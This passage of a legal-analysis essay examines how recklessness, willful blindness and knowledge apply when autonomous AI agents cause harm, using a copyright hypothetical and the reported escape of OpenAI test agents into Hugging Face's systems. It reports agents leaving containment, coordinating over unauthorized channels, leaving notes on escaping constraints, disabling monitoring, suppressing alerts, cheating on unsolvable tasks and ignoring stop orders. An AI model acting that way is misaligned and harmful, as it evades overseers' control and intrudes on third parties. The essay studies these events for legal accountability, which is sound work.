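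Knowledge doesn't pass downwards from the deployer to the developer, so the email the deployer received on day 3 doesn't give the developer notice, however close the two companies are. The developer learns of the objection only if the deployer forwards the email or the photographer writes to the developer directly. A careful photographer would therefore write to both companies on the same day. *Quoine* doesn't support attributing the deployer's knowledge to the developer, because Boonen was both B2C2's programmer and its director, and the court didn't need to attribute one company's knowledge to another.

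### The price of each date

Without any warning, the most a court could award for the 800 photographs is $30,000 each, or $24 million. Willful copying raises the limit for a photograph to $150,000. The table shows how each of the four warnings affects the maximum total, assuming that copies made after the day of the warning were willful and all others were not.

| Warning | Later copies | Maximum for later copies | Maximum for all 800 | Whom it most plausibly binds |
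|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, web page read by the agent | 760 | $114 million | $115.2 million | The deployer, but only if reading by software counts |
| Day 3, email to the deployer | 680 | $102 million | $105.6 million | The deployer |
| Day 10, letter to the developer | 400 | $60 million | $72 million | The developer |
| Day 14, alert dismissed by an employee | 240 | $36 million | $52.8 million | The deployer |

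These are upper limits, and a court could award far less. The deployer might also argue that the photographs formed a compilation, which the Copyright Act treats as one work. If that argument succeeded, the maximum would fall to $150,000 in total, though having registered and sold the pictures separately would help the photographer counter it.

For the deployer, the main dispute is whether willfulness began on day 3 or day 14, a difference of $52.8 million in the maximum. The photographer will argue that the email reached an address the deployer had given out for messages, and that running a copying agent without reading complaints is reckless. The deployer will reply that receipt is only notice, and that nobody there knew until the alert. Day 14 is safer for the photographer if the employee's job included supervising the agent. Day 1 would add $9.6 million to the day 3 figure, but a court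 would have to extend *Cairo* from contract terms to willfulness.

After *Cox*, the developer realistically faces $72 million in damages only if the court finds that the developer made the copies itself. The photographer also can't add that figure to the deployer's, because two companies that are jointly liable for copying a photograph owe one award for it between them.

What the deployer does after day 14 can also be evidence of its attitude on the earlier dates. In August 1984, investigators told the Bank of New England that McDonough's withdrawals were reportable. The bank still had time to file a report on the latest one, but it filed nothing until a grand jury subpoena arrived the following year. The First Circuit let the jury treat this inaction as evidence of the bank's attitude before the warning. If a deployer let its agent run for six more days after the alert, a photographer could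 likewise argue that the deployer would have ignored the day 3 email even if someone had read it.

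## Recklessness and willful blindness when nobody decided to continue

Even if a court treats an employee's knowledge as the deployer's, it still has to decide how blameworthy the deployer was for letting the agent continue. Nobody at the deployer picked the photographs, so any fault there would lie in another choice, such as launching the agent, leaving it on or not looking at what it was doing.

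Some writers doubt that such a choice is enough. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) imagines a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and comes back weeks later to find a working pyramid scheme. Krook concludes that the user isn't liable, because they never intended a crime. Mondaq is similarly doubtful about prosecuting a hypothetical trading firm for its agent's "spoofing", which means placing orders to move the market while planning to cancel them. The agent had learned from a copy of the federal code that predated the express ban, and the firm didn't know.

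Neither example includes a warning that somebody ignored. If Krook's user saw the pyramid scheme and let it run for another month, that month would result from a human choice, even though the agent still recruited every member.

### Four tests of fault

Under the *Model Penal Code*, recklessness requires conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, so a deployer that never thought about copyright when it launched its agent isn't reckless. Whether a risk is unjustifiable depends partly on the reason for taking it. A hospital may have to keep its blood-ordering agent running while someone looks into a complaint, but the deployer of an agent that collects pictures of lighthouses can pause it.

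In *Safeco*, the U.S. Supreme Court used an objective test for civil cases. Conduct is reckless if it carries "an unjustifiably high risk of harm" and the defendant either knew of the risk or should have known because it was so obvious. A company that misreads a statute is reckless only if it ran a substantially greater risk of breaking the law than a merely careless reader would have. The Court noted that criminal recklessness also requires the offender to actually be aware of the risk. An unopened email could therefore support a finding of recklessness in a civil suit, if the risk was obvious enough without it, but would be poor evidence of recklessness in a prosecution.

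Willful blindness is harder to prove than recklessness. In the leading case, *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a Hong Kong manufacturer called Pentalpha copied everything but the cosmetic features of an SEB deep fryer. It had bought the fryer in Hong Kong, where it carried no U.S. patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to search for patents without telling him about the copying, and he didn't find SEB's. Under the opinion on FindLaw, the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take "deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact".

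The appeals court had accepted deliberate indifference to a known risk. The justices rejected that test because a known risk can fall well short of a high probability, and because a person can be indifferent without trying to stay ignorant. Pentalpha still lost, because the Court could see no reason for keeping the lawyer uninformed except to be able to deny knowledge later. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) observes that the ruling could extend to every federal crime that requires knowledge. Justice Anthony Kennedy, the only dissenter, objected that willful blindness isn't knowledge, and that a jury could often infer actual knowledge from the same facts.

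The fourth test, from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu Inc.* (2023), is what the defendant actually believed. The case arose under the False Claims Act, which makes recklessness enough for liability. Two pharmacy chains, SuperValu and Safeway, often had to report their "usual and customary" prices when billing government health programs. The plaintiffs had evidence that Safeway charged $10 for a cholesterol drug in 94% of its cash sales but reported prices as high as $108. The lower court cleared both chains because somebody could reasonably have read the phrase to mean the full retail price. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that the court should have looked at what the chains themselves believed when they submitted the claims.

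The opinion reproduced in the U.S. government's *Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2023) gives the example of a driver who passes a sign reading "Drive Only Reasonable Speeds". The driver can't learn much from the sign alone. But suppose a police officer told the driver earlier that day that any speed over 50 mph is unreasonable. If the same officer later stops the driver for going 80, the driver can hardly argue that someone else might have read the sign differently.

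*Safeco* and *SuperValu* lead to different results when a company privately thinks it is breaking the law but can point to a reasonable reading under which it isn't. According to a footnote in *Safeco*, such a company doesn't willfully violate the credit-reporting statute, but under *SuperValu* it can be liable under the False Claims Act. Copyright seems closer to *SuperValu*, since the Ninth Circuit excuses a defendant that continues after notice only if it reasonably and in good faith believed it wasn't infringing. So, as in *Halo*, a defense that nobody at the deployer believed at the time wouldn't help.

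### From a warning to a finding of fault

To show that the deployer was at fault for copies that nobody decided to make, the photographer could start with evidence of a credible warning. She would then show that a particular person had the ability and the time to stop the agent, and ask the court to infer fault from what that person did.

The officer's remark in the driving example is credible because the officer has authority over speeding and gives a number. In *SuperValu*, a company that managed drug benefits told both chains in 2006 that "usual and customary" referred to discounted prices. The photographer has no official authority, but she can identify her pictures, explain that she owns them and offer proof. An email from someone claiming to own every lighthouse photograph on the internet would not put the deployer in the same position as a notice from her.

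The warning must also reach someone who can act on it. When Summer Yue's agent was deleting her email, she knew what was happening but couldn't stop it until she reached the computer. Recklessness is also harder to establish when the fault lies in not acting, because the definition that *Safeco* quotes from the Restatement of Torts covers an intentional failure to act only if the person owed the victim a duty to act.

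Krook, who relies mostly on English law, explains that failing to act can count as taking part in a crime when a person has the power to control whoever is committing it. The case law involves a passenger in a car who could have intervened. Krook doubts that a developer is in that position while a customer is prompting its model. A deployer's employee with an alert on the screen and a stop button beside it is much closer to the passenger's position. In a civil copyright case, the photographer needs this argument less, because only the size of the award is in dispute.

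Time matters because some agents act faster than people can read an alert. A trading agent might place 1,000 orders between the alert and the employee's first click, and those orders prove nothing about the employee's attitude. The photograph agent makes only 40 copies a day, so an employee who saw the alert on day 14 had the rest of that day and six more days to stop it.

A person's actions after a warning are often the best evidence of what they thought of it. SuperValu executives called their discount program a "stealthy approach" in emails, and Safeway told employees not to put anything about matching Walmart's prices in writing to stores. If a jury accepted the plaintiffs' account of those messages, it could conclude that the chains had understood the warnings. An employee who dismisses an alert usually leaves less evidence of what they were thinking.

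### Delay, a failed fix and no fix

Some delay is easy to excuse, because a careful deployer needs time to check whether a complaint is true. But delay is riskier if the agent keeps working, since each extra day of copying that a court finds willful raises the maximum award by $4.8 million. Spending two days tracing which websites the agent visits looks like diligence, especially if the deployer pauses the agent first. If the deployer lets two weeks pass without making any inquiries, a court has little reason to treat that as delay rather than inaction.

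A failed attempt to stop the copying can both hurt and help the deployer. Suppose the employee blocks the photographer's website, but the agent finds the same pictures on a copy of the site at another address. The attempt proves the employee understood the objection, which hurts the deployer. But it also suggests that the employee thought the copying had stopped, and a person who honestly believes that isn't consciously disregarding the risk that it continues.

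That excuse should end when the deployer learns the fix has failed. It could end earlier under *Safeco*'s objective test, once the failure is obvious. A deployer that blocks the site and checks the agent's log the next morning has done most of what anyone could ask. If it never checks the log, it is relying on an untested fix, and whether that is reckless or only careless depends on how likely the fix was to work.

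Doing nothing after a warning is the hardest response to defend, but it can still be ambiguous. In April 1998, Pentalpha learned that SEB had sued one of Pentalpha's customers over the fryer, then sold the fryer to two more companies. A jury found its infringement willful. But a person who does nothing may have thought the warning was wrong, or may never have read it. The photographer needs evidence to rule out those explanations, such as a message to a colleague or an earlier complaint that the same employee handled properly.

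### A belief that the warning was wrong

Warnings are often mistaken, and a deployer doesn't have to obey every stranger who objects. Safeco thought it owed new customers no notice, because it read "increase" in the statute as requiring an earlier price to compare with. The U.S. Supreme Court found this reading wrong but not reckless, because the statute didn't specify what to measure an increase from, a trial judge had agreed with Safeco, and no appeals court had yet ruled on the question. The plaintiffs pointed to a letter in which a Federal Trade Commission employee had suggested the opposite view to an insurance company's lawyer. The Court gave it little weight, because it contained little analysis of the point and its writer called it an informal opinion that didn't bind the Commission.

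*SuperValu* may allow the same excuse. According to the opinion, if the pharmacies had honestly read "usual and customary" to mean retail prices, this might have been "a forgivable mistake". But the excuse requires that someone at the company actually held that belief at the time.

Suppose the deployer's employee reads the photographer's objection, finds an invoice from a picture agency and concludes that the deployer has already paid for these photographs. If the invoice turns out to cover a different photographer with a similar name, the deployer has infringed, but probably not willfully. The excuse is weaker if the photographer replies that she has never used an agency, because the employee then has a specific reason to check the invoice again.

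Asking a lawyer helps only if the lawyer knows the facts. Pentalpha's opinion letter made its position worse because Pentalpha had hidden the copying from the lawyer who wrote it. A deployer that asks whether collecting online pictures is generally lawful, without mentioning that an owner has objected, would have the same problem. *Safeco* left open whether good-faith reliance on legal advice is a complete defense.

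### *Morris* and reckless damage under the computer fraud statute

In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the internet. He wanted to expose weak security without disrupting anyone's work, so he designed the program to check whether a computer already had a copy. He also made it copy itself one time in seven even when the answer was "yes", in case administrators faked that answer. The program checked far more often than he expected, and computers at universities and military sites crashed. Dealing with it cost each site from $200 to more than $53,000.

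In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit upheld Morris's conviction under the computer fraud statute. Morris argued that prosecutors had to prove he intended to cause the loss, but the court held that "intentionally" applied only to his access to the computers. He had tried to limit the harm by sending out anonymous instructions for killing the program, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late. The attempt couldn't reduce his liability, because his guilt depended on what he intended when he released the program. A failed fix helps a defendant more when the alleged fault is their response to a warning.

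Congress has since rewritten the provision. The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030* (2015) now lists three offenses in paragraph (a)(5), with different mental states for the damage.

| Offense | Conduct | Damage | Usual maximum sentence, first offense |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) | Knowingly transmitting a program, code or command | Intentional | 10 years |
| (B) | Intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorization | Reckless | 5 years |
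| (C) | Intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorization | No mental state required, but there must also be loss | 1 year |

The ten-year and five-year maximums apply if the offense caused one of several listed harms, such as losses of at least $5,000 in a year. "Damage" means impairing the integrity or availability of data or a system. Copying the photographs probably isn't damage, since the originals stay where they were, but sending so many requests that the photographer's shop goes offline would be.

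Offense (B) looks well suited to an agent that runs out of control. For the damage, a prosecutor would need to prove only that the deployer was reckless, and an ignored message such as "your bot is crashing our site" would be good evidence of that. But the prosecutor must also prove that the deployer intentionally accessed the computer without authorization, and a deployer may not know which computers its agent has entered.

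In 1986 Congress changed "knowingly" to "intentionally" in a neighboring provision to exclude "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access, and the Second Circuit read the provision used against Morris the same way. Morris didn't choose each computer either, but he intended to enter computers where he had no account, and he designed his program to do so, partly by guessing passwords. A deployer that asks for pictures of lighthouses has no such intent. Early cases offer little guidance here. Kerr (2003) explained that most laws against unauthorized access require knowledge of both the access and the lack of authorization, but that defendants had so far disputed their mental state only when the offense also required damage.

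Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, argue that a company could be reckless if it tells a highly capable model to exploit software flaws, disables its safeguards and leaves it some route to the internet. They wrote after OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. They rely on *Morris* and on *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), where a judge found that the plaintiff had adequately alleged intent after a remote update damaged a car's system. Their argument is persuasive about damage but less so about access, because Porsche meant to reach its customers' cars and Morris meant to enter other people's computers. As they acknowledge, no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

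Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had entered the systems of three outside organizations during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a "misconfiguration" had left some of the test environments online. On that account, the people running the tests didn't mean to enter any outside computer, and what they did sounds very much like careless access.

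Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) suggests that when a user gives vague orders to an agent with known hacking abilities, courts may have to consider whether the intrusion was foreseeable enough to satisfy the statute. That would be a very broad reading of "intentionally", since failing to prevent a foreseeable harm is usually negligence. The paper makes a stronger case for willful blindness, which might apply to a company that deliberately avoids finding out how its agents get their results. Even then, *Global-Tech* would require the company to have believed that unauthorized access was highly probable.

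A warning can solve much of this problem for one target. If a website's owner writes that the agent is logging in without permission, a deployer that reads the letter knows which computer the agent is entering and that the owner objects. If it leaves the agent running, it can no longer say that the software chose a target nobody knew about. It can still argue that it merely failed to act, or that the law treats somebody else as the one accessing the computer. The letter is also little evidence of what the deployer knew about the next website the agent finds.

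The statute gives a site's owner less recourse against the developer. It allows civil suits for violations but not for negligent software design, so the owner can't sue under it solely because the developer built the agent badly.

### What a deployer can be taken to know about agents

A deployer may answer a warning by saying that it had told the agent to respect copyright notices and expected it to obey. The strength of that answer depends on what the deployer knew about agents that disregard their instructions.

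Krook reports that one of the Chinese company Alibaba's agents hacked a server during training to mine cryptocurrency. Alibaba's researchers wrote that this behavior was "not requested by the task prompts". In February 2026, a programmer described how an agent had published a "personalized hit piece" on him after he rejected its code. Yue's agent kept deleting email despite three orders to stop. Anthropic's disclosure about its security tests followed in July.

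Alston & Bird now tells companies that an agent will go rogue at some point. A deployer that has read such advice can't easily claim it never considered the possibility. But knowing that agents sometimes misbehave is different from knowing that this agent is copying this photographer's work. These incidents attracted attention partly because they were unusual, and they don't show how often an ordinary agent ignores an ordinary instruction. If that happens once in a million tasks, the risk may not be substantial enough for recklessness, at least where the likely harm is modest.

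Public incidents are more useful for judging a deployer's response to a warning. Someone who had never heard of an agent ignoring an order might have thought it enough to add "do not copy from this site" to the system prompt. By late 2026, relying on that instruction alone is harder to defend unless somebody also checks that the copying has stopped. The deployer's own experience matters even more. Alston & Bird notes that proving intent would be easier if an operator had ignored earlier warnings, switched off safety controls or failed to respond to repeated signs of unauthorized behavior.

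Krook cites internal tests and audits as evidence that developers knew what their agents might do. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their risk assessments, since a documented analysis can be an effective defense against a claim of recklessness. But the document can also prove that the company knew of the risk, so it helps only if the company took the precautions it described. Krook would avoid some of these disputes by making users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. Victims would no longer have to prove that the user knew of the risk, but users who took sensible precautions could still be liable.

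### The dismissed alert

The agent made its last 240 copies after an employee dismissed the alert on day 14. If the alert contained a plain statement that the owner of a named website had refused permission, and the employee could have paused the agent, the result under each test depends mainly on whether the employee read the alert.

| Test | The employee read and understood the alert | The employee clicked without reading |
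|---|---|---|
| Conscious disregard (*Model Penal Code*) | Probably met, since pausing the agent would have cost little | Not met by the click alone |
| Obvious high risk (*Safeco*) | Met, unless there was a reasonable basis for thinking the copying lawful | Arguably met |
| Willful blindness (*Global-Tech*) | Usually unnecessary, because the employee already knew of the refusal | Met only if the employee thought an objection highly likely and avoided reading about it |
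| Actual belief (*SuperValu*) | Met, unless the employee honestly thought the objection was wrong | Not met, unless the employee was aware of a serious risk |

*Safeco* is the photographer's best authority if she can't prove that anyone read the alert. The risk was written on the screen, and few places would be more obvious. The deployer will reply that its employees see 300 alerts a day and that nearly all of them are trivial. *Safeco* itself gives that reply some support, because the Court worried that people would treat notices like junk mail if insurers sent them to almost everyone. The volume of alerts may excuse the employee, but it helps the company less if managers knew that staff were clicking through everything and kept relying on the alerts as their only check.

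Willful blindness would fit better if the employee had turned the alerts off. Suppose the first three objections that month were genuine, and the employee then muted the whole category to avoid dealing with a fourth. Muting is a deliberate action, and the earlier objections are evidence that the employee thought another was likely. A single click on "dismiss" is much closer to the indifference that *Global-Tech* found insufficient.

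Under *SuperValu*'s approach, which a copyright court could borrow but doesn't have to, the employee's explanation matters. "I thought we had a license" could defeat willfulness if the employee had some basis for thinking so and other evidence supports it. "I assumed legal was handling it" is weaker, because it shows that the employee took the objection seriously but left the agent running. The photographer would then want to know whether the employee had told the legal department.

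## The lawsuits over OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says none of its staff intended this. But some of them had already seen agents breaking the rules of their tests, and the lawsuits that followed depend largely on how the company interpreted those signs. A nonprofit sued in September. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, CNBC thought this was the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems. California's attorney general sued in November.

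In these cases, OpenAI has less room than Perplexity to dispute who was acting, because it can't attribute its agents' actions to a customer. OpenAI built the agents, set their tasks and ran them on its own research systems, so it was the developer, deployer and user. It is harder to establish what OpenAI knew than who was acting.

### What OpenAI's staff saw, and when

Most of the public evidence comes from a technical report that OpenAI published on August 26. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on July 16, but Willison notes that the company didn't yet know which AI model was behind it.

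| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent exchanged messages through an unauthorized channel, and agents reached the internet when they weren't supposed to | An internal team |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a cybersecurity test | The responders, who let the test continue |
| July 5 to 7 | Responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. They shut it down and made fixes, and testing resumed | The responders and their leaders |
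| July 11 to 13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | Nobody, by OpenAI's account |
| July 16 and 17 | Hugging Face announced the attack, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected | Staff knew of the attack but not whose agents were responsible |
| July 19 and 20 | Another alert led OpenAI to stop the tests and then to connect them with the attack | Security staff, then executives |
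| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed its role | The public also knew |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders of the July 5 response did not realize that the message channel existed or why it mattered, although an internal team had observed it in late May. According to the technical report, the responders on June 27 had linked their alert to the same channel, but this information apparently didn't reach the leaders of the July 5 response.

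Under the approach in *Bank of New England*, a court could add these pieces together and treat OpenAI as having known, when it restarted the tests on July 7, that its agents had reached the internet without permission, had been cooperating without permission and had seized control of an internal service. A court that followed the D.C. Circuit would ask whether any one person knew all of this, or whether OpenAI was reckless to have no reliable way of bringing the information together. The technical report concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Admitting that the company could have done better is closer to admitting negligence than knowledge.

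The same report describes two May episodes that look more like the later attack. In these episodes, agents doing other work used login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting the second episode to the intrusion that Hugging Face disclosed, and the report doesn't indicate that anyone noticed either episode at the time. If nobody did, the episodes show what OpenAI could have found in its own records but are weak evidence of what anyone knew.

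The two sides also describe the discovery of the attack differently. The California Attorney General says in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it. In its July 21 disclosure, OpenAI (2026) credited its own security team with finding the suspicious activity and Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the attack on its side. According to the technical report's chronology, both companies contributed. OpenAI's own alert started the investigation on July 19, and Hugging Face confirmed the next day that, after the attack, it had already replaced some of the credentials OpenAI had found.

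In both versions, OpenAI learned of the intrusion no earlier than July 13, the day it ended. Anyone who wants to show that OpenAI willfully entered Hugging Face therefore has to rely on the earlier signs.

### The letter from 15 attorneys general

On August 3 the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 attorneys general from other states wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asserting that OpenAI had been "on notice of the risks." They listed what they called red flags: an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's constraints; monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests; and employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data the tests produced. OpenAI hadn't yet published its technical report, so these allegations rest on press accounts, some from unnamed sources. The attorneys general didn't identify who at OpenAI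 had seen the notes or when.

The attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records, including anything about earlier intrusions and any employee's concerns about safeguards. They warned that failing to do so could lead to sanctions for destroying evidence. They also demanded that the company stop all internal tests that push its models towards advanced hacking until it could show it was able to run them safely.

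OpenAI could lawfully have refused the letter's demand to stop, because the letter wasn't a court order. As notice, the letter was still about as strong as a warning can be. It went to the person in charge, identified a particular activity, gave reasons and asked the company to end that activity. The drug-enforcement agents in the FedEx case never asked FedEx to stop. The letter doesn't name a future victim, but it hardly could, since the danger it describes is that agents will choose their own targets.

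The letter came too late to affect the July intrusion. OpenAI had blocked the test involved on July 20, and by July 23 its staff had reported shutting down all work with the family of models mainly responsible. The letter would matter if OpenAI restarted similar tests and the agents got out again. OpenAI's defense would then depend on what it had changed in the meantime. In August it said it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and spending much more on monitoring its models' written reasoning. If OpenAI restarted with such precautions in place, it wouldn't be ignoring the warning, even if they failed. Its conduct would be much harder to defend if it restarted under deadline pressure before they were ready.

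### LASST's suit and the word "knowingly"

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on September 29 in San Francisco Superior Court. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST accuses OpenAI of "knowingly and without permission" accessing Hugging Face's computers, or causing the access, in violation of section 502 of the California Penal Code, the state computer crime law that Amazon also used against Perplexity. The right to bring a civil suit under section 502 belongs to the owner or lessee of the computers, and Hugging Face hasn't sued. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, called Hugging Face "the obvious potential plaintiff" and said there were structural reasons it hadn't sued.

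LASST therefore sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and lets a plaintiff use a breach of another law as the "unlawful" practice. The Unfair Competition Law doesn't itself require intent, but a plaintiff who relies on a breach of section 502 must also prove the mental state that section requires, so LASST must prove that the access was knowing. LASST also cites AB 316, which bars defendants in California from blaming the AI, but LASST must still prove knowledge.

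*OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the complaint makes two arguments about knowledge. It alleges that the agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". For the allegation about the agents, LASST relies on their written reasoning, some of which described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". To accept this allegation, a court would have to find that a model can know something on a company's behalf. The ordinary law of agency gives it little reason to do so, because that law treats software as an instrument.

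The allegation about employees fits existing law better but needs stronger facts. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST's position is that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were running amok. The public record supports the narrower claim that some employees knew of some earlier misconduct. It contains no evidence that anyone knew between July 11 and 13 that agents were inside another company's systems.

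That leaves willful blindness. LASST points out that OpenAI switched off its usual safeguards against hacking and gave the agents tasks they couldn't solve as intended. OpenAI's figures lend this some support. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their unauthorized messages were among those 198. A company that gives very persistent software an apparently impossible task should expect it to look for ways to cheat.

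But expecting agents to cheat isn't the same as believing they will probably break into another company. The deliberate avoidance that *Global-Tech* requires is also hard to find, because OpenAI's staff investigated both the June alert and the July outage. Letting the June test continue may have been a bad decision, but people who investigate an alarm and underestimate it haven't avoided the facts. LASST would have a stronger case if it found a message showing that someone proposed a wider search of the agents' activity and a manager refused because of what it might reveal.

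LASST's second claim avoids most of this difficulty because it doesn't depend on the word "knowingly". LASST argues that leaving outsiders to bear the harm of OpenAI's unsafe decisions is an unfair business practice, whether or not it breaks another law. But California courts still disagree about how to define unfairness when the plaintiff isn't a competitor, so it is difficult to predict how a judge would apply the term to tests of AI models.

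LASST must also show that it lost money or property itself. It alleges that its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the incident. In 2023, California's supreme court accepted a similar theory from a doctors' association that had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. OpenAI may answer that briefing people about AI incidents is ordinary work for a group like LASST.

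LASST is asking for an injunction rather than damages. The injunction would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" any computer without authorization, including through its agents. Under that wording, the dispute over what OpenAI knew would return the next time an agent escaped, because OpenAI could say it had believed its test environment was secure. The injunction would still give OpenAI clearer notice, since a court order that names a company is much harder to misread or underestimate than an alert from a monitoring tool. LASST also asks for an order against unfair practices that threaten the public with serious harm. An order that required specific precautions would be easier to enforce, because the judge could check whether OpenAI had put them in place without having to determine what anyone there believed.

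### California's claims

California's suit, filed on November 16, makes claims under the Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and that the testing itself endangers the public. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

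The complaint alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. The difference between "ignored" and "missed" would decide a claim that requires knowledge, because someone who ignores a sign has seen it, while someone who misses it may only have been careless. California doesn't have to choose between the two at this stage, and it may never have to for much of its case.

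In the deception claim, for example, the complaint says OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight. The usual test under the Unfair Competition Law is whether a statement is likely to deceive the public, regardless of the speaker's intent. The May and June incidents could therefore help California as evidence that the assurances were inaccurate, even if no executive heard about them. OpenAI can respond that it described its safeguards fairly and never promised they were perfect, so the exact words of each assurance will matter.

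Public nuisance covers conditions that harm health or interfere with property and affect a considerable number of people. A California appeals court held manufacturers liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew the hazard this would create. They didn't need to know which child would fall ill. By analogy, California might have to show that OpenAI knew its tests were hazardous, but not that it knew its agents would enter Hugging Face.

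The parties would then dispute how specifically to describe the hazard. California notes that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Those warnings are good evidence that OpenAI knew AI models could become dangerous hackers, but weaker evidence that it knew this test environment could not contain them. The July 5 findings are stronger evidence of that, since agents had by then taken over part of the environment. It is also far from certain that a court will treat a company's software testing as a nuisance. The lead paint case, by contrast, involved hazardous material that was already on the walls of people's homes.

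Willfulness matters again when a judge sets the penalty. The statute allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation and lists the willfulness and persistence of the misconduct among the factors to consider. California says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each loss of control counted as one violation, the maximum would be about $200,000 for each defendant, which is trivial for OpenAI. If each misleading statement to each user counted, the maximum could be enormous. The other remedies could cost more either way. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the state wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from practices the state considers risky.

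Much of the complaint concerns what happened or came to light after July. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists alleged incidents at the RubyGems software repository, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites, and reports that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organizations that its agents entered their systems. Boone adds that OpenAI reported in October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. All of this bears on whether the danger is continuing, which a judge will want to know before ordering OpenAI to change how it works, but none of it shows what anyone knew on July 7.

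According to Bot Mutiny, Florida's attorney general also sued OpenAI, in June, and on September 28 asked a court to block the company from developing models without independent oversight. On November 12, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. LASST's founder is among their lawyers, and Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) again asks for an injunction instead of damages. It alleges that several companies have been investigating first dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of cases in which models acted without human intervention. An allegation that the problem is common to the industry makes the risk harder for any developer to overlook, but it also supports OpenAI's complaint that California has singled it out.

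### OpenAI's defense

OpenAI calls LASST's suit "completely without merit". Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said California's suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the company says it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. California disputes how open OpenAI has been, saying it answered the state's subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted documents, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

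The technical report contains a more substantial defense. OpenAI switched off safeguards to measure what its models could do, since the safeguards would stop them from trying. It relied on isolation to keep the tests safe. The agents escaped through a previously unreported weakness, and OpenAI describes their actions as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test. It also says the protections on its commercial products would have flagged the activity as unsafe.

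This is a good answer to the suggestion that OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face or knew it was doing so. It is less convincing about the decision to resume testing on July 7. The day before, OpenAI had told a software supplier about a previously unknown flaw that its agents had found and used. A company that has just seen its agents find one such flaw has reason to suspect they will find another, even if the first has been fixed.

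OpenAI replies that its staff saw a security hole and closed it, but hadn't yet understood what the episode meant for containing the agents. If a law requires conscious disregard of a risk, that may defeat liability, provided the people who approved the restart really thought this way. Under *Safeco*'s objective test, a court would ask whether the danger was too obvious to miss. Agents that had taken over an internal service were plainly a danger to OpenAI's own systems. How obvious the danger to outsiders was is more debatable, and depends a good deal on whether the people who approved the restart had heard about the unauthorized internet access in May.

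METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the agents, so California or LASST will have to use internal messages and testimony to explore what managers read, said and decided. Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote the report with a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to Jackson and Ford's summary in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (2026), the investigation found that around 1,200 agents collaborated through the message channel and about 700 took part in the attack. Jackson and Ford also argue that OpenAI missed several chances to spot the activity, and they find the limits of the investigation even more worrying than its results.

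Much of the plaintiffs' case comes from the two reports, and Bot Mutiny notes that LASST's account of the incident draws heavily on them. OpenAI would have been harder to sue if it had published nothing. Under California's rules of evidence, a plaintiff generally can't use safety improvements made after an accident to prove that the defendant was at fault for it, but that rule doesn't cover the underlying facts, such as who saw the June alert.

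### Which signs could make which event willful

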